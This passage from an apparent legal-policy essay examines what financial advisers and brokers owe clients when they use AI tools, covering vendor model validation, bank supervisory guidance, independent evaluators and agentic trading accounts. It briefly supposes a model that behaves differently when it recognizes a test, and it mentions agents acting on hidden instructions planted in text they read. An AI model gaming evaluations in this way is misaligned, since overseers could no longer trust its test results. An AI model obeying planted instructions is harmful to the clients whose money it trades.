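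Banks are usually much larger customers than advisory firms, yet even they struggle to get information from technology companies. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators complain that the companies running banks' core systems sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) describes service providers as growing in market power and complexity.

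A vendor's report can still be useful if the adviser questions it as the Ninth Circuit wanted the executives to question Arthur Young's. If the brochure claims 98 percent accuracy, the adviser could ask which version the vendor tested, on how many clients, who judged the answers, and what happened in the other 2 percent of cases. If the vendor cannot answer, the figure is no better supported than Arthur Young's 60 percent discount, and the adviser would need an outside review or tests of her own. Without either, she should not rely on the tool for recommendations.

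### How banks check models they did not build

US banks have long faced this problem. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance saying that banks should manage the risks of vendors' models by the same principles as their own. Regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, but many descriptions of bank practice still cite it.

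The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that its principles still apply even if a bank never sees a vendor's code, data or methodology. It describes sound practice as understanding the vendor model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. Outside parties may validate the model, after which the bank should compare its output with real outcomes and keep checking that it remains fit for its purpose. For some models, the guidance says, comparing results with those of other models is more practical than examining the underlying theory.

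An advisory firm could borrow most of this, though comparing one language model with another calls for some caution because they often make the same mistakes. But the guidance does not cover the systems the firm is most likely to buy. In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI (including chatbots) and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving." They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it.

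Despite the exclusion, generative and agentic tools remain subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, now have a set of questions and risk tiers for examining banks' use of AI.

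In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after the wording of a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that banks base their controls more on the consequences of a failure than on the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An advisory firm could sensibly use the same approach to decide which of its purchased tools need an outside review.

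The OCC is more lenient about independence. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks when it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. This flexibility is realistic, because a bank cannot commission a full review after every update, but it could relax the checks on the systems that a buyer knows least about. The framework also does not impose requirements on banks.

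Separate guidance covers banks' relationships with all outside companies. In September 2026, four agencies proposed replacing the 2023 version, which remains in force. Under the proposal, a bank could decide that other factors compensate for information a vendor won't or can't share, and it could use the work of consultants, auditors, standard-setting bodies or a consortium of banks. But the bank would remain liable for what its service providers do when they carry out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies are taking comments until December 16, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports.

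Advisers should be careful about copying the more permissive parts of this approach. Bank supervisors worry most about material harm to the bank's own finances and breaches of law, so it makes sense to let a bank decide how much remaining risk to accept. But when an advisory firm accepts what it does not know about a model, its clients bear most of any resulting loss.

### What lawyers must know, and the rule advisers never got

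Lawyers are a closer comparison, because they also owe fiduciary duties to individual clients. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limits of the particular tool. They do not have to become experts in the technology, and they may draw on other people's expertise to gain that understanding.

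How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer wants AI to summarize many long contracts. She may not have to reread them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. Unlike a vendor's general tests, that check uses her own documents and her own task.

An adviser could do the same with a sample of old client files, but the answers would be harder to grade. A lawyer can check whether a case exists or whether a summary left out a contract clause, but an adviser has no original to compare a portfolio recommendation with. Two competent planners may disagree about the recommendation, and a mistake may not show up in market results for years.

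The opinion also points to a practical difficulty with giving an outside evaluator complete information. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and the committee says a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Financial advisers also have privacy obligations. They could remove names from client files or create fictional clients with the same mix of ages, incomes and tax problems, as long as they keep the unusual combinations.

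In October 2022, the SEC proposed similar duties for advisers who outsource work, but it did not adopt them. The proposal would have applied when an adviser hired another company to perform a function that the adviser needed to advise clients lawfully and that would probably cause clients material harm if neglected. A tool that drafts portfolios could easily have qualified. Before hiring the provider, the adviser would have had to identify the risks, decide how to manage them, and determine that the provider had the competence and resources to do the work. The adviser would then have had to monitor the provider and keep records of that monitoring.

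Two of the five SEC commissioners voted against the proposed rule on outsourcing by advisers. One of them, Hester Peirce, argued that advisers' fiduciary duty already covered outsourcing. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so no rule specifies the steps an adviser must take with an AI vendor. But if Peirce was right, the withdrawal did not lower the standard of care. SEC staff do not let professionals rely solely on their own firm's approval of an investment, so relying solely on a vendor's approval can hardly be enough.

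### Who could serve as the independent expert

The evaluators who know most about advanced AI models work with the developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

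OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators would pass any check of their qualifications and can see far more of a model than a customer can, but neither program tests how a particular advisory firm uses the model. Studying whether a model can conduct research unaided reveals almost nothing about the advice it gives a widow with a small pension. The developers also control access and must agree to the scope, so an adviser would have to ask what the evaluators did not examine and what the redactions removed.

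Outside evaluators' findings could still affect how much an adviser trusts other evidence. If evaluators reported that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, for example, the adviser would have reason to discount clean results from her own tests. She should therefore read the published reports on any model she relies on, or have someone explain them to her.

To get evidence about her own use, an adviser would need a consultant or testing company that can run the actual product on clients like hers. The contract with the vendor would have to permit the tests, and the evaluator would have to be free to tell her everything it found, even if neither could publish it. The evaluator should have no financial interest in the sale. The adviser would still have to read and question the report, but she could do that with some knowledge of finance and very little of computing.

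### Whether small firms can afford it

Requiring this much evidence could keep small firms from using AI. Testing a tool costs about the same however many clients a firm has. The 250 hours needed to review 3,000 test recommendations would cost $25,000 at $100 an hour. A firm with 10,000 clients would spend $2.50 per client, while one with 200 clients would spend $125. If the small firm gives up on AI, its clients may pay more or wait longer for advice. Worse, its employees might use public chatbots without telling anyone.

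Sharing the work would remove much of this disadvantage. If 50 small firms commissioned the same 3,000 tests together, each would pay $500. Banks may soon have a similar arrangement. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has been in early talks with trade groups about a body to certify technology providers, according to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026).

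*The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill, describes a draft plan from July that gives more detail. The body would write standards, use independent assessors to check vendors and their products against them, publish a list of those that passed, and continue to monitor certified vendors. Participation would be voluntary, and a bank could still use a vendor not on the list. The firm questions whether such a body would have the expertise to certify new technologies, and asks who would pay for it in the long run and whether a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice.

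Advisers have no shared body that tests AI tools, but one would suit them well. It could test the tools on a large library of fictional clients, repeat the tests after each update, and publish the failures by type of client. It would also have more power than a small firm to demand information from vendors. But firms might treat its certification as a safe harbor, as they have with proxy voting advice, and most of them might buy the same certified tool.

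A firm would therefore need to supplement a certificate with some local checks, mostly on the clients whom the shared tests covered poorly. For example, a firm that specializes in farmers could run 60 of their files through the tool and have a planner review the results, which would take five hours at five minutes a file. If the files are a fair sample and the planner finds no failures, the firm can rule out a failure rate above about 5 percent for farmers. That limit is too high to use the tool without review where a bad answer could cause a family to lose its land, so a planner would still have to check every recommendation.

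## Where a model differs from a security

A firm accused of not understanding its AI tools could object that most of the law cited against it concerns securities, and that a language model is not a security. A model has no prospectus or fixed terms. It usually helps to produce advice and is seldom what the client buys. Its risks depend on the task, no market price reflects its mistakes, and the rules refer to an "investment or investment strategy." Most of these differences change what an adviser has to find out but do not remove the duty to do so. The wording of the rules gives the firm a stronger objection, because it excludes many AI recommendations by broker-dealers from the best-interest rule.

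### No prospectus and no fixed terms

A company that sells bonds to the public usually has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it is materially misleading. The interest rate and repayment date are set when the bond is issued, so an adviser who studied the bond in January still knows its terms in June. The developer of a language model may publish a description and some test results, but it does not have the same liability for omissions as a bond issuer, and it can replace the model at any time.

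An adviser's fiduciary duty applies even though a model has no prospectus. UBS's options strategy had no offering document either, and the SEC still expected advisers to understand it.

A security can also change after an adviser recommends it. The manager of an actively managed fund, for example, may replace every holding within a year. Advisers can still recommend such a fund because its documents limit what the manager may do, and a US fund needs a shareholder vote to change the policies it has labeled fundamental. An AI subscription seldom comes with such limits, so the adviser has to create them. She could negotiate them with the vendor, or run a downloadable model on the firm's own computers, where the version changes only when the firm changes it. If she can do neither, she has to know how often the tool changes and who would notice a change.

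### An ingredient of the advice

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (September 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that finance professionals can use for research, financial modeling and client materials. A client whose adviser uses this tool is not buying it, so the adviser's duty to investigate a recommended investment does not literally cover the tool.

The SEC's 2019 interpretation still gives grounds for including the model in the duty of care. It quotes a treatise by Tamar Frankel and Arthur Laby that divides advice into three stages: determining the client's needs, choosing a strategy to meet them, and choosing the securities. According to Frankel and Laby, the duty of care "relates to each of the stages." If a model's assessment of the client's needs is wrong, the advice is wrong from the beginning, however well the adviser understands the securities.

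The SEC also points to Form ADV, in which advisers describe their business to regulators and clients. An adviser must use the form to explain the material risks of each significant investment strategy "or method of analysis" it uses. The SEC adds that the adviser needs to consider those risks when deciding which clients should get a recommendation. An AI system that screens funds could well be a significant method of analysis, and a firm that has never looked for the system's risks can hardly explain them.

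An adviser needs to know less about a model when someone rechecks more of its work. Suppose the model summarizes a fund's documents and reports an annual fee of 1.5 percent instead of 0.15 percent. An adviser who looks up the fee will catch the mistake without knowing much about the model. But if the model ranks 4,000 funds and she sees only the top five, she cannot notice a good fund that it wrongly left out, so she would need evidence of how well the model ranks funds.

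### One model, many uses

Someone who pays $1,000 for shares can lose at most $1,000, whatever her reason for buying them. The possible loss from using a general-purpose model has no such limit because it depends on the task, and the same model can add up a month's spending or advise a widow on whether to cash in her pension.

A single test score can hide this variation. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own personal finance benchmark, which combines the quality and accuracy of answers across a range of difficult tasks. If budgeting and investments each counted for half the score, a model could reach 79 by scoring 90 on budgeting and 68 on investments. An adviser who judged its investment answers by the overall score would overestimate them.

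The adviser has to understand a particular use of the model, which is easier than understanding everything it can do. A firm that uses a model only to summarize meetings does not need to know how it would allocate a pension. But the firm must be able to keep the model to its intended use, and a conversation can move outside it. A client who asks how to save for a car may ask about shares six messages later.

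The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned its executive director, Sheldon Mills, to lead a study of how AI could change retail finance, and published it as the Mills Review in July 2026. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review recommends that the FCA test how its rules on advice, guidance and financial promotions apply to "conversational journeys."

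### Harm that no price shows

When a fund falls in value, the client sees it on her next statement. Bad advice from a model can be much harder to notice. Suppose a tool consistently recommends 10 percentage points too little in stocks, and stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than bonds. The client's annual return is then 0.4 percentage points lower. On a $100,000 portfolio, that is $400 in the first year, far less than ordinary market movements. If the portfolio would otherwise have grown by 6 percent a year, after 20 years she has about $297,000 instead of $321,000, and her statements never show the difference.

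The duty still applies despite this difference, since the SEC faulted the UBS advice even though the accounts were not yet losing money. But monitoring changes, because an adviser can spot a failing fund by reading account statements, while to spot a failing model she would have to compare its recommendations across many clients.

Fiduciary duty is less useful when the harm spreads beyond a firm's own clients. According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risks shift from harm within a single firm toward harm across the whole system. If AI tools at 1,000 firms all sold the same fund on one morning, they could drive down the price for everyone, even if each firm had a good reason to sell for its own clients. An adviser should consider whether her clients could get caught in such a sale, but she does not owe a fiduciary duty to the market. Regulators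 would have to deal with the wider danger, and the review calls for the FCA to have its own AI tools to detect it.

### The words of the rules

The SEC staff's bulletin uses "investment or investment strategy" to mean a product, an investment strategy, an account type or a series of transactions. An AI subscription at $20 a month does not clearly fit any of these categories.

The best-interest rule covers a broker-dealer's recommendations of securities, strategies involving securities, and accounts. A broker who suggests a chatbot for tracking household spending has recommended none of these, so the rule does not require him to understand the chatbot. The rule does apply if he recommends an account that an AI system manages, or tells the customer to follow the system's stock picks.

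Investment advisers have a weaker argument, because their duty covers the whole relationship with the client. The SEC's interpretation cites a federal court's statement that section 206 of the Advisers Act, unlike the antifraud provisions for other parts of the industry, does not require a connection to the purchase or sale of a security. It also cites a treatise noting that the SEC has applied the section to wrongdoing that "did not specifically involve securities."

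The SEC extended the duty of care to all *investment* advice, but a tip about software may not qualify. The SEC's interpretation also does not address impersonal advice, meaning advice that does not claim to meet a particular person's needs. The duty is therefore less certain to apply when an adviser praises a budgeting app in a newsletter than when he recommends it to a client after going through her debts.

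### Why a security was never essential

The best reply to the firm's objection is that the duty of care has long covered decisions about things other than securities, such as which account type or sub-adviser to use. The SEC has also said that the duty covers every service an adviser undertakes for a client, including casting shareholder votes.

Choosing an AI tool to help select a client's portfolio may be most like choosing a broker to carry out trades. An adviser who chooses brokers must look at more than the commission. She should consider the quality of the broker's research, its ability to execute trades, its financial responsibility and its responsiveness, and she should evaluate the results "periodically and systematically." The broker's performance affects how much money the client ends up with, even though the client is not investing in the broker. Much the same is true of the AI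 tool.

The SEC has also acted against advisers over their own models, as the Transamerica and Two Sigma orders show. The Wilson Sonsini memorandum by Caiazza and colleagues describes an earlier case, against Timothy Dembski, a hedge fund founder who let his co-founder take complete control of operating and monitoring a trading algorithm. When Dembski learned that the algorithm was not working as expected, he neither followed up nor told investors. Although the investors had bought into a fund, much of the case concerned the supervision of software.

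I find this reply convincing for any tool that affects how a client's money is invested, but it does not extend to software that books the adviser's meetings. It also does not bring a broker's chatbot recommendation within the best-interest rule or settle how much an adviser has to know. A firm can compare the price a broker obtained with the market price at the time, but no similar benchmark exists for most AI recommendations.

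That question is harder to answer because adviser law gives little guidance in gray areas, such as the honest use of a poorly understood model. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* explains that this is because much of the law grew out of enforcement actions, which the SEC generally brings over egregious violations.

### When the developer updates the model

An update creates new work for an adviser mainly if she has a continuing duty to monitor. In that case, she must also check from time to time whether the client's type of account or program is still the right one, and a significant update to an AI system that manages the account is a good reason to check again. Brokers, and advisers who sell one-time plans, usually have no duty to follow later updates.

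However, these professionals know when they recommend the tool that it will change and that they won't check it. The SEC staff expect them to understand an investment's key characteristics, and the likelihood of change is surely one of them for an AI-managed account. If a tool is safe only when someone checks each new version, recommending it to a client who will have nobody to check it is already careless when the adviser makes the recommendation. The adviser could choose a tool with a fixed version, arrange for someone else to monitor it, or recommend something simpler.

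Advisers and clients can agree on how often to monitor, as long as the adviser explains the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. If an adviser checks a tool every 90 days and updates arrive at random, each update runs unchecked for 45 days on average. That may be acceptable for a tool that reviews a portfolio once a year, but not for one that trades every morning. The SEC suggests that an adviser may need to tell clients whether it will make extra checks after market events. The equivalent for AI would be an extra check after each significant update.

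Updates also differ in importance. OpenAI launched its consumer finance feature in May 2026 with GPT-5.5, and by September its product for professionals was running on GPT-6 Astra. If a developer puts a newer model into a tool that does the same job, the adviser has to repeat some tests, but her original reasons for choosing the tool may still hold. If the update adds a new task, she may have no relevant tests for it. If it lets the tool move money, clients no longer have the chance to ignore a bad suggestion before they lose money on it.

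Consumer finance tools already differ in whether they can make payments. Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI describe their personal finance tools as read-only, while Meta's Muse can make credit card payments after the user approves them.

A client's original consent may not cover later changes to a tool. According to Aveni's summary, the Mills Review found that one-off consent may not be enough when a system acts continuously. The same should be true under US law when a tool changes substantially. For example, a client who agreed to software that sorts her spending has not agreed to let it trade her shares.

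An adviser may not know that the developer has updated a model. If the developer announced the update, she has little excuse for missing it, at least for a tool she has agreed to monitor. If the developer didn't announce it, a court should ask whether she had a reasonable way of noticing. For example, she could run the same ten test clients through the tool every month and look for changes in its output larger than its usual variation. That would take little effort and catch some unannounced updates, though not one that affects only a type of client missing from the ten.

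### Four ways to classify a model

A court or regulator could treat an AI model as an investment strategy, a delegate, office equipment or a product. The right choice may change as a firm gives the model more to do. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Mills Review's key message as AI moving from a "back-office efficiency tool" to a more autonomous part of regulated services, which raises questions about outsourcing and authorization.

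| Treated as | Before use | After an update | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment strategy | Understand its risks, rewards and costs, and which clients should avoid it | Ask whether it still suits each client whose account the adviser monitors | Correct the advice, find the affected clients and tell them |
| Delegate or sub-adviser | Check the provider's competence and set limits on the work | Review the provider again, as after a change of portfolio manager | Seek compensation from the provider and consider replacing it |
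| Office equipment | Confirm that it does the particular job | Rerun some cases with known answers | Treat the mistake as the firm's own |
| Product | Learn what it is for and pass on the maker's warnings | Tell the client about important changes | Direct the client to the maker, and answer for any careless recommendation |

An AI system that manages a portfolio fits most easily under investment strategy, because it does the same job as a set of trading rules. Of the possible classifications, this one requires the adviser herself to understand the most. That requirement is excessive for a model that only corrects the grammar in her letters.

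If the model is treated as a delegate, the adviser would have to meet the tests for choosing and supervising an outside expert. Nobody can sue software, so the delegate would have to be the company that provides the system. Under a typical vendor's contract, the adviser would have to do all the work of supervising that company but would have little chance of recovering money from it.

A spreadsheet or a transcription tool is naturally classified as office equipment. The law places few requirements on how a firm's spreadsheet works because the firm answers for the results and can check them. That approach works for an AI system when wrong answers are easy to recognize, but it works badly when a model writes portfolio recommendations, because rerunning a few familiar cases will not reveal which clients get poor recommendations.

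If the client buys the system herself, it may be a product, much like tax software. Product liability law lets people harmed by a defect claim against the manufacturer, but it rarely covers lost savings. US courts generally do not allow these claims for purely financial loss. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software sold after December 9, 2026, including defects that a manufacturer introduces through updates, but it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for investment losses. A client who lost money would have to rely mostly on contract law, consumer protection law or a claim against her adviser.

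The label a firm gives an AI system is unlikely to settle which standard applies, though firms will be tempted to choose the least demanding one. When a firm is both a broker and an adviser, SEC staff decide which standard applies from the facts of the relationship, and the role the firm claims may not be decisive. A court would probably treat an AI system the same way and look at what the firm let it do.

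### A budgeting assistant that starts suggesting investments

Suppose an adviser manages a client's $400,000 retirement portfolio for an annual fee and also helps with her household finances. In March, the adviser recommends an AI budgeting assistant. The client connects her bank account, and the assistant finds $300 a month that she could save. In June, the developer announces that the assistant can now suggest investments. In July, the assistant recommends that she move $40,000 from her savings account into a technology fund. Her adviser knows that she needs this money for a house deposit in the spring. She buys the fund, it falls by 25 percent, and she loses $10,000.

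If the assistant is a product, the client's first complaint is against the developer, but product liability law probably does not cover her loss. The adviser would be responsible only for recommending it carelessly in March or failing to pass on the June announcement. This classification suits the original budgeting tool but is inadequate for an assistant that recommends funds to a client whose investments the adviser manages.

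The equipment classification hardly fits, because the client, not the adviser, uses the assistant. The classification would matter if the adviser used the assistant's spending figures in a retirement plan. She would then have to check the figures, but checking them would have nothing to do with the technology fund.

The adviser may have delegated part of her work, since she had agreed to help with household finances. If so, she should have chosen the provider carefully and limited the assistant to budgeting. In June, the assistant went beyond the job she had given it. She might have been able to turn off the investment suggestions, and if the app did not allow that, she could have told the client to ignore them or stop using the app.

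By July, the assistant was supplying something very close to an investment strategy. An adviser who kept recommending it would need to know which clients it might mislead. An obvious example is a client with a large cash balance set aside for a house, because the assistant had access to the balance but may not have had information about what the money was for.

I think the adviser would be in a weak position if she knew about the June change and did nothing. She had a continuing relationship with the client, knew about the deposit, and could have prevented the loss with one phone call. Her best defense is that recommending a budgeting app was never investment advice, so she had no duty to monitor it. That defense is stronger if she mentioned the app in passing than if she made it part of the client's financial plan. An adviser who sold a one-time plan in March and never heard from the client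 again would probably not be liable for what the assistant did in July.

An adviser who recommends a real tool of this kind may not be able to say the change was a surprise. OpenAI's finance feature launched with a dashboard showing portfolio performance, and the company invited questions about investments. It also announced plans with the financial software company Intuit to go "from answers to action", including credit card applications and tax estimates for stock sales. The Next Web wrote that those plans would turn ChatGPT from a passive advisory tool into something closer to a financial services platform. Anyone who recommended the feature only for budgeting had good reason to expect it to expand beyond that.

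OpenAI says the feature is not a replacement for professional financial advice. That warning may help OpenAI, but it helps the adviser much less, because a client who hears about the feature from her own adviser could reasonably assume that a professional has looked at it.

In the UK, the client's adviser might be the only regulated firm involved. According to Aveni, the Mills Review says general-purpose models already provide "advice-like support." The term means highly personalized output that would count as regulated advice if it fell within the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what the FCA supervises. TLT, another law firm, notes that a general-purpose service may narrow someone's options or recommend a course of action without being part of a traditional financial services relationship.

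CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that about a quarter of UK consumers trust AI tools for financial guidance, but few realize that formal routes to compensation will not apply. A disappointed client may therefore turn to the adviser because there is nobody else to pursue.

The position could change. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists securing and adapting the regulatory perimeter as the first of its seven recommendations. According to Skadden, the review recommends that the FCA study general-purpose models within three to six months. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. In October, an FCA executive said that its answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clearer, according to Curvestone. In the United States, Brian Daly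 of the SEC has left open whether AI tools might require registration, according to Vigilant.

Advisers will probably face this kind of case often. Shannon Reid, president of Osaic, a network of more than 10,000 advisers, told InvestmentNews that she would not give her own bank details to a "totally unregulated AI tool." But she expects advisers to spend more time helping clients navigate AI. Those who do will have to decide which tools to recommend, and clients may keep using a tool long after an adviser recommends it.

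### Where the securities reasoning fits

The reasoning from securities law fits best when an adviser recommends that an AI system manage a client's money. The system is the subject of the advice, as a strategy or a sub-adviser would be. The adviser has to learn about the system's failures and updates instead of reading a prospectus, but the argument is otherwise the same. The argument is weaker for general-purpose tools such as the budgeting assistant, at least until they begin to affect investments. Until then, contract and consumer protection law have to cover much of what happens.

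The reasoning about securities needs some adjustment when an adviser uses AI to prepare her own advice. She has to understand the model as a method of analysis, and the care she owes depends on how much of its work she can check. The law on compliance procedures and outside experts covers some of what the reasoning about securities leaves out.

The securities reasoning is least applicable when a firm only connects a client's AI agent to an account. Cohen reports that Robinhood began offering this kind of trading to retail investors in May 2026. Charles Schwab's chief executive says his firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts. A broker that gives an agent access may never have recommended it. If the agent buys the wrong shares, the dispute is likely to begin with whether the client authorized the trade and who must bear the loss, which are questions of agency and contract law.

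## Who owes the duty when an AI agent acts for a user

An AI agent that picks and buys shares for a customer does work for which a human adviser would owe a fiduciary duty. Several US brokerages began letting customers connect AI agents to live accounts in 2026, under contracts that make the customers responsible for whatever the agents do. Whether any company involved still owes the customer a duty depends on legal definitions much older than the technology.

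### How customers give an agent access

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that its customers could connect their own AI agents to a brokerage account. The customer opens a separate account, puts money into it, and links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems operate other software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's commands, which include looking up prices, simulating an order and placing one. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

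According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can place orders only in its own separate account. A customer with $80,000 in her main account and $2,000 in the agent's account has therefore exposed only the $2,000 to its trades, as long as it cannot borrow. The agent can trade without her confirmation if she has told it to.

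In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app and reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May. Users of the built-in version choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The comparison site Finder gives later figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades.

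*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reviewed 14 brokers and found that seven ran their own connection for AI agents. They differ most in whether a person has to approve each order.

| Service, as of November 2026 | Does the customer approve each order? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Only if she turns approvals on, where available | Separate account; no cap on order size |
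| Robinhood, built-in agent | Yes, unless she turns approvals off | Separate account; no cap on order size |
| Public, Agentic Brokerage | No, she approves the strategy once | No cap that she can set |
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Yes | No documented caps |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous trading | No | Separate cash-funded partition; no margin or short selling |

Interactive Brokers (2026) launched its service on June 1 with the promise that "The Client Approves Every Trade." By late October it was offering a version without that step. To qualify, a client must approve at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. That gives the client some experience of the agent, but ten good trades are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 percent.

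Public uses the word "agent" more narrowly than Robinhood does. Under its *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the customer describes a set of recurring or conditional transactions, and the AI translates her words into confirmation screens. Once she confirms, Public carries out the instructions without alerting her before each trade. If she has specified which fund to buy and when, her instructions are similar to the standing orders that brokers have long accepted. A Robinhood customer can give an agent much more freedom, for example by asking it to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

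Even an approval step does not guarantee that a person has looked at the order. At tastytrade, another broker in Inskip's review, an agent must do a trial run of the exact order it wants to place and get a confirmation token before it can submit the order. This stops it from testing an order for one share and then submitting an order for 1,000. But the agent can get and use the token without a person's involvement.

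A user who checks the agent's work may still miss a mistake. Inskip told Claude that she expected an oil fund trading at $127.66 to reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to design an options trade. Claude chose the later of two expiration dates partly because it offered "an extra week of time for the same cost." Inskip, who has 15 years of experience in the industry, calculated that if the fund hit $140 just before the earlier date, the later trade would be worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one about $8.30. The extra week would therefore have cost about $200 on a standard contract for 100 shares. Many customers would have seen a correctly completed order with a confident explanation and approved it.

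In *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the law firm Debevoise expects review to get harder as the tools become faster, because a time-sensitive trade can lose its value while someone checks it.

### The letter from Congress

On June 23, 2026, eight House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these services. Their letter, published by Bill Foster's office (2026), describes disclaimers in which brokers say they do not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Robinhood's launch announcement contains the same five verbs. The lawmakers wrote that such disclaimers create uncertainty about the legal responsibility of brokers, AI developers and investors.

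They asked what the SEC had already done, including whether it had approved any of the services or consulted the AI companies. They also asked about safeguards such as limits on funding and order size, approval procedures and transaction logs. Other questions were about agents that act on false information or on hidden instructions planted in text they read, and about many similar agents trading the same way at once.

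The lawmakers asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent can "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's obligations, including those under the best-interest rule. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether either would have to act in the user's best interest. Finally, they asked whether Congress needs to pass new legislation.

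The signers asked the SEC for written answers by July 31, but it does not appear to have published any by early December. The senior signers were ranking members, the leaders of the minority party on their subcommittees, so they could not force the agency to respond.

In a speech that spring, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy." This leaves responsibility for outside agents largely unsettled, because a broker can reply that the customer deployed the tool. Atkins then named four areas in which the SEC should clarify the law, all concerning trading on blockchains. The question of investment advice remains open, and his colleague Brian Daly has also asked whether an agent's output might be marketing material, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division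 of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda*.

### The software

An AI agent cannot owe a fiduciary duty under current law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, describes agency as a relationship between two persons, both capable of holding rights and owing obligations. One, the principal, agrees that the other will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other consents. Under the Restatement's commentary, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had failed.

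The word "agent" is misleading when applied to an AI system. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue for a breach. An AI agent has no money to pay damages and nothing to lose from a judgment. Giving it legal personality would help the user only if somebody also had to fund or insure it.

The Restatement's rule is also incomplete, because it governs only the user's relationship with outside parties. A trading agent involves at least two other companies, each of which might owe the user a duty of its own.

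### The broker

A broker owes the best-interest duty only when it makes a recommendation. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2019, it kept FINRA's existing approach to identifying recommendations, which depends on the facts of each case. Relevant factors include whether a communication could reasonably be seen as a call to action and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely a communication is tailored to a customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

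In *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), FINRA's predecessor, NASD, addressed when a broker recommends securities through an online tool. A broker that lets customers search a wide range of securities by their own criteria has generally not recommended what they find. But NASD treated it as a recommendation when a tool used a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance to display particular securities she could buy to meet her goal, even if no employee had spoken to her.

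Under this approach, Robinhood has a strong argument that it does not recommend the trades an outside agent makes. The customer chose the agent, another company runs it, and Robinhood only receives the order. Robinhood's general advertising of agentic trading does not recommend a particular share. A regulator could still argue that Robinhood had recommended an investment strategy or a type of account, especially if it urged a particular customer to open such an account, but ordinary marketing would be weak evidence of this.

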